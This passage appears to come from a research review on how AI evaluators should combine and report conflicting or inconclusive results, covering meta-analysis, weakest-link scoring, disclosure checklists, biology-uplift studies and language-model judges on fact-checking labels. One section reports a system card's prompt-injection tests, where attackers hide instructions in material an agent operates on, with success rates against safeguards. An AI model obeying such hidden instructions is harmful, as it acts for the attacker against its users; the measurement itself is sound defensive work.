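Now suppose two testers' results really conflict. One records 45 successes in 50 attempts and the other records 5 in 50, on what they both believe is the same task with the same setup. Adding their counts gives 50 successes and 50 failures, and therefore Beta(51,51) again. This time the distribution is wrong, because it concentrates around 50% while one tester saw 90% and the other saw 10%.

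| What testers saw | Probability that the rate is at least 50% | 95% credible interval, all counts added | Verdict on "at least 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% | unsettled |
| One tester: 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% | unsettled |
| Two testers: 45 of 50 and 5 of 50 | 50% | 40% to 60% | conflicting |

The single probability is the same in all three rows. The interval distinguishes the first row from the other two, and the verdict distinguishes the last, so an evaluator needs both to tell the three cases apart.

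A more careful Bayesian analysis would estimate a separate success rate for each tester and how much testers differ, instead of adding the counts. This gives rates of about 88% and 12% and a very wide prediction for a third tester, which is more information than the verdict contains. But it requires an assumption about how much testers usually differ, and two testers provide little evidence to check that assumption.

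The verdict adds a warning that no one should combine these results yet. It doesn't need a prior belief, and it can cover studies that measured different things. But it leaves out a lot, including the size of the disagreement. If the testers had recorded 36 and 14 successes instead of 45 and 5, the verdict would still be "conflicting", even though the results would be much closer. An evaluator who can produce a distribution should therefore publish it alongside the verdict.

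### Combining several studies

Medical researchers who need a single estimate from several trials of one treatment usually use meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. A common-effect meta-analysis assumes that every trial measures the same true effect, so the results differ only by chance. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, and estimates both its average and its spread. This variation is called heterogeneity.

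Here are two invented sets of three trials. Each trial measures uplift in percentage points with a standard error of 4, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way.

| | Trials that agree | Trials that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in each trial | 8, 10, 12 | 0, 10, 20 |
| Common-effect estimate | 10 (5.5 to 14.5) | 10 (5.5 to 14.5) |
| Estimated spread of the true effect (standard deviation) | 0 | 9.2 |
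| Random-effects estimate | 10 (5.5 to 14.5) | 10 (−1.3 to 21.3) |

The common-effect analysis gives the same answer for both sets because it assumes that any disagreement is due to chance. The random-effects analysis compares the spread of the results with the spread that chance would cause. Results of 0, 10 and 20 have a variance of 100, of which chance accounts for 16 (the standard error squared). The remaining 84 is the estimated variance of the true effect, which gives a standard deviation of 9.2.

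If all three trials had the same true effect, results this far apart would occur about 0.2% of the time. Analysts often report I², the share of the variation that exceeds what chance would produce, which is 84% here.

The average of 10 points can then mislead a reader who wants to predict the result in a particular setting. If the true average were 10 and the standard deviation 9.2, the uplift would lie between −8 and +28 points in 95% of settings. The standard deviation is a rough estimate, because it comes from only three trials. Random-effects analysis also gives small trials relatively more weight than common-effect analysis does, which is a drawback if the small trials are the poorly run ones.

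Sediqin and colleagues, for example, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds and found 75% of tasks stable in one and 54% in the other. Under the coding rule, these results contradicted the claim that at least 70% of tasks are stable. Pooling the same counts gives 68% in a common-effect analysis (interval 61% to 76%) and 65% in a random-effects analysis (interval 45% to 85%). Both intervals include 70%, so the verdict becomes "unsettled".

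Pooling seems better here because it uses both rounds, while the coding rule gave the first no weight. Of the two intervals, the random-effects one probably reflects the uncertainty better, since something seems to have changed between the rounds, but two results give very little information about how much rounds usually vary.

Pooling makes no sense when the evaluator knows why the results differ. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 100% in the other, and the average, about 85%, doesn't describe its performance in either. A separate claim about each setup is more useful.

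Meta-analysis also needs a common measure, which the computer and laboratory studies of novices lack. An evaluator could convert both results to ratios, as the illustration of the coding rule did, but the average of the two ratios wouldn't be the uplift in any task someone might attempt.

### The weakest score

Results can also conflict when one model does well on some tests and badly on others. Leaderboards usually average the scores. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that this creates "trust inflation", meaning more confidence in a system than its weakest result justifies. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average of 0.79 suggests a competent system, but the model is often wrong about facts. They propose weakest-link scoring, which uses the lowest score, 0.41.

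Gilda and Gilda's argument applies to serial abilities, where a failure in one makes another worthless. A coherent answer with false facts is wrong, so accuracy and coherence are serial. Performance in English and Spanish is parallel, because a model can be useful in one language and bad in the other. Gilda and Gilda would combine parallel abilities differently, since neither depends on the other.

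They tested the effect of the choice on HELM, a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University.

| | HELM Capabilities | HELM Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 54 |
| Tests | 5 | 10 |
| Correlation between the two rankings | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 21 places |
| Models in the top five of both rankings | 4 | 0 |

On HELM Lite, none of the five models with the highest average scores is among the five with the highest minimum scores. The correlations show that the two rankings still agree fairly well further down. On HELM Capabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fifth by average score to twelfth by minimum score because it scored 0.28 in mathematics.

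This shows that the choice matters, but not that the weakest score is better. On HELM Lite, the weakest score consistently comes from a translation test, at about 0.26. The test uses BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation, so a good translation with different wording can score badly. Ranking models by their weakest score on HELM Lite is therefore largely ranking them by BLEU, and the lowest score doesn't mean much unless the scores are on a common scale.

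Weakest-link scoring may seem too severe, because a model that excels on nine tests out of ten gets its worst score. Gilda and Gilda answer this objection by treating the minimum as one end of a range. They set a pessimism level from 0 to 1, where 0 gives the highest score, 0.5 gives the average and 1 gives the lowest. One way to set the level at 0.75 is to give half the weight to the average and half to the minimum, which gives a combined score of 0.60 in the example. They want evaluators to state the level they use. They recommend the minimum for uses where safety matters, because they think overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

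This is a good answer to the complaint about severity, and stating the level takes no extra work. But the argument confuses a model's score with the reliability of the evidence. An accuracy of 0.41 can be a very reliable measurement of a poor ability. Gilda and Gilda also cap how much each kind of evidence can count, at 0.70 for a language model that acts as judge and 0.95 for a controlled human study. A suite that uses both is capped at 0.70. That makes sense if the conclusion depends on both, but if the judge only provides a second opinion, it is odd that adding it should lower an evaluator's trust in the human study.

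The recommendation also needs care for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. If five tests measure the same dangerous skill and the model does badly on four, the minimum would make it look safer than the average does. The cautious choice is to report the highest valid score, since one sound success shows what the model can do.

Weakest-link reasoning helps when someone has to complete every step of a process, because the chance of completing them all can't be higher than the chance of completing the hardest one. Active Site's trial provides numbers to check this against.

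| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Average of the three | 34% | 28% |
| Lowest of the three | 16% | 12% |
| Product of the three | 2% | 1% |
| Novices who completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Averaging the success rates for the separate tasks greatly overestimates how many novices can do the whole job. The lowest rate is a true upper limit, but it is still two or three times too high. Multiplying the rates gives a figure that is too low, because it assumes that success at one task is unrelated to success at another, when novices who succeed at one are more likely to succeed at the others. The best estimate comes from having people attempt the whole job.

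### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the studies disagree about.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Studies of the same quantity differ by no more than chance would explain | One pooled estimate with its interval |
| Studies of the same quantity differ by more than chance, and nobody knows why | A random-effects estimate with the spread, and a verdict of "conflicting" if sound results fall on opposite sides of the threshold |
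| Studies differ for a known reason, such as the setup | Separate claims, each with its own estimate |
| Studies have no common measure | A verdict on each claim, without a pooled number |
| There is little or no evidence | A full distribution, and a verdict of "unsettled" |
| Someone must complete several steps | A test of the whole process, or the weakest step as an upper limit |
| Abilities are independent of one another | Every score, without an average |

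The evidence on novices and biology needs more than one of these forms of reporting. The computer study and the laboratory trial have no common measure, so they need separate verdicts. Within the laboratory trial, a distribution is more informative than the verdict "unsettled". Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis, for example, gave an 85.5% probability that models help on a typical task. A reader who saw only "unsettled" might think the trial had found nothing, but the probability alone might not make clear that the benefit could be close to zero.

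## What should a report say when results conflict or settle nothing?

Most people who hear about an evaluation see only a summary of it, often one word. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "Medium" for persuasion in the model's system card, which describes its safety testing. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the results behind that rating. OpenAI had tested text and voice separately, against thresholds it registered in advance.

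| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | articles by professional writers | recorded clips and conversations with people |
| Result | no more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | 78% of the human effect for clips, 65% for conversations |
| OpenAI's rating | medium, "marginally" | low |
| Published score | Medium | Medium |

More than 3,800 people took part in the voice study. When OpenAI surveyed them again a week later, the effects were close to zero (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips).

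Taking the higher of two ratings is sensible if the rating decides which safeguards a model gets, but it misleads as a description, because someone could quote "medium" about a voice assistant that OpenAI had rated low. The system card gave enough detail for a patient reader to retrace the rating, but people are more likely to repeat a label than the paragraphs under it. The label could have given both results in five words: "Text: medium, marginally. Voice: low."

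### Company reports since 2025

In reports on biological risk from the following year, it was often harder to trace how the results led to the conclusions. In the system card for o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On one of four knowledge and troubleshooting tests, o3 scored near the top of the scale, and on the other three it matched or beat experts. OpenAI still placed it below the threshold for high risk, without explaining which results would have put it above.

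Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model didn't yet have dangerous abilities in this field. It gave no human scores for comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added them and found Gemini ahead of human experts on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On one test the experts had answered a harder version, which flatters Gemini.)

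The companies may have been right. A model can beat experts on written questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, as Active Site's trial suggested. But the report has to include that argument, because without it the scores seem to contradict the companies' conclusion.

Reed and colleagues graded the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were met in full by at least one report, eight more were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. For instance, no report fully described its elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

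All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the grading involved judgement. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before publishing. They suggest that developers leave out details of elicitation because these could help attackers or competitors, and that a company that weighs all its evidence together may not want to commit to a formula. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for many individual benchmarks but doesn't explain how they combine.

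According to Samadi, Anthropic makes a similar point in its own policy, acknowledging that it can't yet specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. That is a fair reason not to publish a fixed rule, but a weaker reason not to say, once the results are in, which of them mattered most and what different results would have meant.

Some later reports are better. Samadi's example is Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compares the model with two thresholds for biological risk. The model scored above the lower threshold on all three relevant tests but didn't cross the higher one. Anthropic also reported the highest score from several versions of the model, which is a better measure of a dangerous capability than an average. The assessment included no human trials or expert red-teaming, because Anthropic judged the model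 not notably more capable than one it had already released.

The same card contains an untidy result. Anthropic measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and tested the model with and without extra safeguards. These are the results for an agent that operates a computer with extended thinking switched on:

| Share of attack goals achieved | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
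|---|---|---|
| In one attempt | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| At least once in 200 attempts | 42.9% | 50.0% |

The claim "Safeguards reduce successful attacks" describes only the top row. The bottom row seems to contradict it, but 42.9% and 50.0% match 6 and 7 goals out of 14, so the difference may be a single goal. The verdict on whether the safeguards stop a persistent attacker of this kind is therefore "unsettled". Readers can work this out only because Anthropic printed both rows, and it would have been easier if the card had also given the number of goals.

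*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases may not be typical, since people tend to retest prominent models. Still, they suggest that much of the disagreement between evaluations goes unseen because nobody has run a second test.

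Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. So when two scores differ, a reader often can't tell whether the setups differed too.

### What a report should disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues state that the points measure how well a company reports its tests, so a poor test can score highly if the report describes it fully.

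Small details in these groups can change a verdict. The Virology Capabilities Test has an easier version with one correct answer per question and a harder one that requires the model to pick every correct answer. OpenAI's report on o3 used the easier version, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran the harder version and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Both results were accurate, but they support different conclusions about whether o3 was better than o1. The easier version had probably stopped separating strong models. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference.

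The criteria on interpretation matter most when results are mixed. Under one of them, the developer should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it wrote this down before testing. McCaslin and colleagues give a model answer with five invented conditions, any three of which would raise the risk level. One condition is that AI improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.

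That number shows how hard such conditions are to write. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models quadrupled novices' odds of a correct answer and helped them outscore the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. But accuracy rose by only about 12 percentage points overall and 23 on that test, so neither gain would meet the condition. A report should therefore state its condition both as a ratio and in percentage points.

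Another criterion is that a report describe notable disagreements among the people who interpreted the results. In the invented example, three of eight team members object to the risk rating, each for a different reason, and outside experts then review it. Developers may find this the most uncomfortable item on the list, but it takes the least work because it requires no new tests. Readers would learn whether the "medium" rating was unanimous or backed by a narrow majority.

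STREAM covers only benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on human trials and point evaluators to the standards medical researchers use for reporting them. A report on Active Site's trial would need to follow those standards as well.

Government bodies have concentrated on method. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a draft guide published in January 2026. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results, and it recommends reporting "qualified claims". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports this recommendation. The Princeton researchers also want reports to make clear that one run doesn't establish reliability, and to specify in each claim whether a person will check the model's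 work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too little for a system that acts alone.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) similarly asks evaluators to state what their test is for, which configuration they tested, and how uncertain the result is, while withholding details that would enable misuse. The best-practice document for automated tests from the international network NAAIMES (2026) does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow it closely and still have no advice on what to write when two results conflict.

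NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

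Suppose two models are tested on a 200-question benchmark, and each model gives the same answers on every run. Model A gets 160 right and model B gets 150. Only A is right on 25 questions, and only B is right on 15.

| Claim | Difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B on these 200 questions | 5 points | none, since repeated runs never vary | supported |
| A beats B on questions like these | 5 points | −1 to +11 points | unsettled |

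Both verdicts come from the same 400 answers. If a report gives only "A beats B, 80% to 75%", readers have to choose between the verdicts themselves, and most will assume the broader claim.

### Failed models and failed tests

Even a well-described score can hide tests that didn't work. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a common format for recording evaluations of AI agents. Each claim is about one kind of behaviour, such as obeying an instruction the agent should have distrusted, and has one of seven states. The right-hand column applies these states to the coding rule.

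| State | Meaning | Effect on a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable, pass | the agent behaved as it should | counts |
| Applicable, fail | the agent did not | counts |
| Not applicable | the behaviour wasn't relevant to this test | doesn't count |
| Unresolved | the evaluator couldn't decide | doesn't count |
| Evidence invalid | the evaluation failed | repeat the test |
| Evidence incomplete | the evaluation failed | repeat the test |
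| Evaluator error | the evaluation failed | repeat the test |

An ordinary benchmark would usually record the last three as zeros, which makes the agent look worse, or drop them without saying so. This format reports them without counting them against the agent, and it never counts an unknown result as a pass. In one of Bousetouane's examples, an agent scores 96.1 for resisting hallucination. The explanation attached to the score shows that the agent failed two of the 16 checks that counted, and that eight more didn't count because of faults in the evaluation. A third of the 24 checks therefore yielded no information about the agent, which the score alone doesn't show.

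Excluding faults can make the score too high. If the grading software breaks more often on long or difficult tasks, the remaining checks will be the easier ones. A report should therefore give the number of faults and where they occurred.

When someone retests a behaviour, the format also records whether it ever happened separately from how often it happened again, so a later failure to reproduce it doesn't erase the original event. This would suit dangerous capabilities well, because a report could state that a model "has done this once" and that it "did it in one of five repeats" without either statement weakening the other.

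Bousetouane also restricts the word "proven" to claims where code or a named person made the decision and the evidence shows what the agent actually did. Agreement among a panel of language models isn't enough, even if it is unanimous. Bousetouane adds that "proven" still doesn't mean true, since the code or the records could be wrong. The definition is careful, but most readers will understand the word differently, so "meets the evidence rule" would have been safer.

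The format has no way to mark evidence as conflicting. Each record covers one evaluation, so two evaluations with opposite results produce two records that each look complete, and someone still has to compare them and write the verdict. The format is also a new proposal from a company that sells evaluation tools, and its usefulness will depend on whether other companies adopt it.

### Evidence and agreement in other fields

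Climate scientists and doctors have been summarizing conflicting studies for much longer than AI evaluators have. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these ratings, they judge their confidence in the finding, from very low to very high. These confidence levels are not probabilities, which the IPCC expresses in separate terms such as "likely", meaning at least 66%.

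Rating evidence and agreement separately does much the same work as distinguishing "unsettled" from "conflicting".

| | High agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Robust evidence | supported or contradicted | conflicting |
| Limited evidence | often unsettled | usually unsettled |

The match isn't exact, because the IPCC considers evidence most robust when independent lines of it are consistent. Studies that conflict sharply therefore score lower on both evidence and agreement. For AI evaluations, it would be better to rate the quality and amount of evidence without regard to its direction.

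Under the coding rule, Zhang and colleagues' result is enough to make "models at least double novices' odds of a correct answer" a supported claim, but by the IPCC's standards one study with 57 novices would be limited evidence, however clear its interval. A report should therefore print the number of studies, and of separate teams, next to the verdict.

Many health organisations use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results, or studies whose participants or outcomes differ from the ones that matter.

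Inconsistency between studies is another reason to lower the certainty of the evidence. Reviewers look at whether the estimates differ widely, whether the confidence intervals overlap, and how much of the variation exceeds chance. They then look for an explanation in the participants, treatment, outcomes or methods. If they find a convincing one, they can report separate results for each group. Otherwise, they lower the certainty by one level, or by two if the inconsistency is very serious. Differences in effect size alone matter less if every study shows a benefit large enough to act on.

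This order of work suits AI evaluations, where differences in setup explain many disagreements. GRADE also rates each outcome separately, so computer tasks and laboratory tasks would get their own ratings. Active Site's trial would start with a high rating because it was randomised, then lose one or two levels for imprecision because it had only nine successes. If the question were about real weapons, it would probably lose another level because its tasks only stood in for the real steps, which would leave the rating at low or very low.

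GRADE suggests wording for each certainty rating. A treatment "reduces" deaths if certainty is high, "probably reduces" them if it is moderate, and "may reduce" them if it is low. Evaluators could easily adopt this wording, but they also need to give the reason for the rating, because "low certainty" can mean that there are few studies or that good studies disagree. GRADE's reviewers explain the reason in notes, which many readers will skip. Evaluators can put it in the verdict itself by calling the results "conflicting" or "unsettled".

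### The short version

Even a report that explains all its results needs a headline. METR described how it chose one after its 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

METR considered leading with the finding that the programmers had misjudged AI's effect on their work. The evidence for this was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, because the interval for the slowdown almost reached zero but stayed far from the programmers' forecasts. METR also thought the misjudgement would apply more widely, and suspected that the slowdown might not apply to other kinds of work or to later models.

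But this would have meant choosing the message that fitted METR's expectations. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly, and its earlier work on how long a task agents can complete had suggested the same. If they were wrong, playing down the slowdown would have hidden the evidence. METR therefore put the slowdown in the title of its main chart and added as much context as it could to the title and subtitle, including the programmers' experience and the size of their projects.

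METR also considered giving only the data and leaving readers to interpret them, but thought other people would then write the summaries, with less knowledge and perhaps less care. Instead, it writes the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper.

METR's choice to limit its headline to experienced programmers and early-2025 tools has held up fairly well. Its later study pointed towards a speedup, as METR had half expected, but the headline is still correct. "AI slows programmers down" would have needed a retraction. The same discipline applies to an unsettled result, when researchers may be tempted to replace an awkward finding with what they believe anyway. They can include that belief if they label it as theirs.

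### A model entry

The biology studies show what an entry for one capability could contain. This example entry has three claims about mid-2025 models, such as o3, because a single claim would hide most of what the studies found.

| | Computer tasks | Laboratory tasks, as a ratio | Laboratory tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: models... | at least double novices' odds of a correct answer | at least double novices' chance of finishing three core tasks | raise that chance by at least 10 percentage points |
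| Results for | Zhang and colleagues: 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | none | none |
| Results against | none | none | Hong and colleagues: −1.4 (about −10 to +7) |
| Results that don't count | none | Hong and colleagues: 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | none |
| Number of studies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict | supported | unsettled | contradicted |

The two laboratory verdicts come from the same nine successes in the same trial. They differ because the chance of finishing was so small that doubling it would add only about seven percentage points. An evaluator who reported only one verdict could make the trial look reassuring or useless, depending on which one they chose.

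The rest of the entry applies to all three claims.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Coding rule | A result counts for a claim if its whole 95% interval is at or above the threshold, and against it if the whole interval is below. Otherwise it doesn't count. |
| When the thresholds were set | After the results were published. |
| Elicitation | Novices chose their own prompts. In the laboratory trial they had four hours of training, and the models ran without the usual safety classifiers. |
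| Results left out | A pilot at Los Alamos (3 of 5 succeeded with ChatGPT, 1 of 5 without), because it tested a different, shorter task with help from experts. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, because it gives no comparison with novices who had no model. |
| Other estimates | An analysis that the laboratory team designed after seeing its results gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task. |
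| Not asserted | That models are useless in a laboratory. That better answers at a computer lead to better laboratory work. Anything about trained scientists, newer models or the making of a weapon. |
| What would change the verdicts | See below. |
| Expiry | Early 2026 for any use of the entry as evidence about current models. |

The thresholds of 2 and 10 are illustrative. An entry has to disclose that its thresholds were chosen after the results, so that a reader can check whether a slightly different number would have changed the verdict. For the laboratory ratio, any threshold from 0.25 to 2.6 gives "unsettled", which is reassuring. For the gain in points, a threshold of 5 would change the verdict from "contradicted" to "unsettled".

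The line for claims that the entry doesn't make guards against a common misuse of scores. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo writes that a benchmark score can serve as a compass, showing which of two models is better, or as a certificate, showing that a model is good enough for some purpose. When researchers built a fresh test set for the image benchmark ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the ranking of the models hardly changed, so the scores had worked well as a compass and poorly as a certificate. Koyejo thinks the real failure comes when people use a number made for one of these purposes for the other. Listing the excluded claims can't prevent this, but it makes the mistake easy to point out.

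The entry should also be specific about what would change a verdict. "More research" is no help to anyone planning a study. Suppose someone repeated the laboratory trial with 500 novices in each group, and 33 of those without models (6.6%) finished the core tasks, as in the original. The approximate results for the claim that models at least double the chance would be these:

| Novices with models who finish | Verdict on "at least double" |
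|---|---|
| 42 or fewer (up to 8.4%) | contradicted |
| 43 to 96 (8.6% to 19.2%) | unsettled |
| 97 or more (19.4% and above) | supported |

Even a trial more than six times as large could leave the claim unsettled over a wide range of outcomes. It is better for funders to see this table before spending the money, because they might prefer a different claim, an easier task or a longer trial.

Expiry dates are less common in AI reports, though STREAM similarly asks developers to predict how performance will change over the next three to six months. The entry sets its expiry date at six months after the end of the trial. That is short for a study that took so long to set up, but newer models came out before it ended.

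An expired entry is still a correct record of the models it describes. The expiry date should also depend on the verdict, because failures go out of date faster than successes. The "supported" claim about computer tasks can last for years, but "unsettled" and "contradicted" claims need early expiry dates.

### One sentence for each verdict

Many readers will see only one sentence from the entry, so the evaluator should write that sentence. Three of the examples below come from the biology studies, and the one for "conflicting" uses the invented case of two testers with opposite results.

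| Verdict | Good summary | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | In one study, novices with mid-2025 models had about four times the odds of answering biology questions correctly (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9), though most of their answers were still wrong. | AI makes novices four times better at biology. |
| Contradicted | One trial found that mid-2025 models did not raise novices' chance of finishing three laboratory tasks by as much as 10 percentage points. | AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. |
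| Conflicting | Two sound tests of the same model disagree, with 45 successes in 50 attempts in one and 5 in 50 in the other, and nobody yet knows why. | The model succeeds about half the time. |
| Unsettled | Only nine of 153 novices finished the laboratory tasks, too few to show whether mid-2025 models halve the chance of success or double it. | The trial found no evidence that AI helps. |

The bad summary for "supported" leaves out the task and the low starting point, and confuses odds with skill. The one for "contradicted" treats evidence against a large gain as evidence against any gain. The average in the "conflicting" row describes neither test.

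The bad summary for "unsettled" is the hardest to avoid, because people write it in good faith. Many readers will take that summary to mean that AI doesn't help. Here it is also inaccurate, since the same trial found that models sped up the cell culture task. A writer short on space could use "too few successes to tell".

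## Do people and automated judges use a conflicting verdict when they have one?

A "conflicting" verdict is useful only if different readers of the same evidence would reach it. Increasingly, those readers are language models, called judges when they grade evidence or other models' answers. Most of what researchers know about how judges handle conflicting evidence comes from fact-checking, where some datasets have had a label for it for several years.

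### Four labels for public claims

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators labelled each one "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out. The headline that gave novices' success rate at cell culture with AI but not without it would get this label, although by the standards of a capability report it is a supported claim with a bad summary.

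One annotator turned each fact-check into questions and answers and chose a verdict. A second annotator saw only the questions and answers and also chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if the new verdicts differed too, the researchers dropped the claim. The dataset is therefore missing some of the claims that people found hardest to label.

To measure agreement, a second group annotated 100 of the claims again. Kappa was 0.619, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which means the two groups gave the same verdict on about 71 claims. A version of kappa that allows for some labels being more common than others was 0.503. Neither figure is very informative about the conflicting label, which applies to only 6% to 8% of the dataset, or about seven claims in a sample of 100. Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not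 report agreement for each label.

### Judges that pick a side

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested how often language models choose "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset's label is "conflicting". The test used 285 AVeriTeC claims, of which 150 had conflicting evidence, 35 had too little evidence, and 100 had evidence that pointed one way. The models received the evidence that annotators had gathered, so a search engine could not have caused them to miss one side.

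A panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) decided by majority vote. Xu then tested four newer models individually.

| Judge | Took a side when evidence conflicted | Took a side when evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three older models | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
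| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu concludes that the judges underuse both the label for conflicting evidence and the label for missing evidence. This is broadly right, though the second column is imprecise because it covers only 35 claims with missing evidence, and GPT-5.6 Terra's gap is probably too large to be chance. On a second dataset, which Xu built by joining Wikipedia passages from before and after an edit, three of the four newer models took sides more often when evidence was missing. More searching may supply missing evidence, but it won't help a judge that already has evidence for both sides.

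These rates come from a prompt that strongly favoured the conflicting label. It listed four situations that call for the label, told the judge not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three examples, all with the answer "conflicting". When Xu's prompt only named the four labels and briefly explained them, the newer models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The paper is inconsistent about whether the stronger prompt also made judges wrongly label more claims as conflicting.

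Xu also turned off the models' extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the results may understate what the models can do with more reasoning. With the same prompt and settings, gpt-oss-120b gave a different verdict on 62 of 279 claims when another company hosted it. An evaluator who uses a model as a judge should therefore record its host as well as its name.

### Seeing a conflict and reporting it

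A judge might choose one side because it missed the evidence for the other. To check this, Xu gave each newer model the claim and evidence again in a new conversation, without mentioning verdicts. Xu asked the model to say whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and to quote a passage for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Xu drew no conclusion about the other two models, because the test often missed conflicts that those models had reported as verdicts.

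In another experiment, the models listed the evidence for and against a claim before choosing a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33 such claims, and its list included evidence against that side for 23.

These two models can usually find the conflict, but finding it often doesn't change their verdict. That isn't always a mistake, because a careful reader can see evidence on both sides and decide that one side is much stronger. The face-mask verdict may be an example. The fresh question also directed the models' attention to the conflict, so their answers don't show that they had considered it when they chose a verdict.

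### The price of fewer one-sided verdicts

Xu tried several remedies on the older panel. Each made the panel take a side on fewer conflicting claims, but also made it less accurate on claims whose evidence pointed one way.

| Method | Took a side when evidence conflicted | Correct on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no "conflicting" label | 88.7% | 95% |
| Majority vote, with the label | 18.7% | 78% |
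| "Conflicting" if any judge chooses it | 10.0% | 67% |
| Take a side only if average confidence is at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| A separate model checks for mixed evidence | 10.0% | 65% |
| Confidence rule and separate check together | 6.0% | 56% |

Adding the label made by far the largest difference. Majority voting hid some of the conflicts that individual judges had found. In 13 of 27 cases where the panel took a side, one judge had declined to but was outvoted. Confidence was a poor guide, averaging 0.90 when the panel wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it rightly did.

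Asking the newer models to list the evidence first had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly reported conflicts on 11 more one-sided claims. gpt-oss-120b gave 14 fewer one-sided verdicts, with no increase in false conflicts. Mistral Small 4 did not clearly improve.

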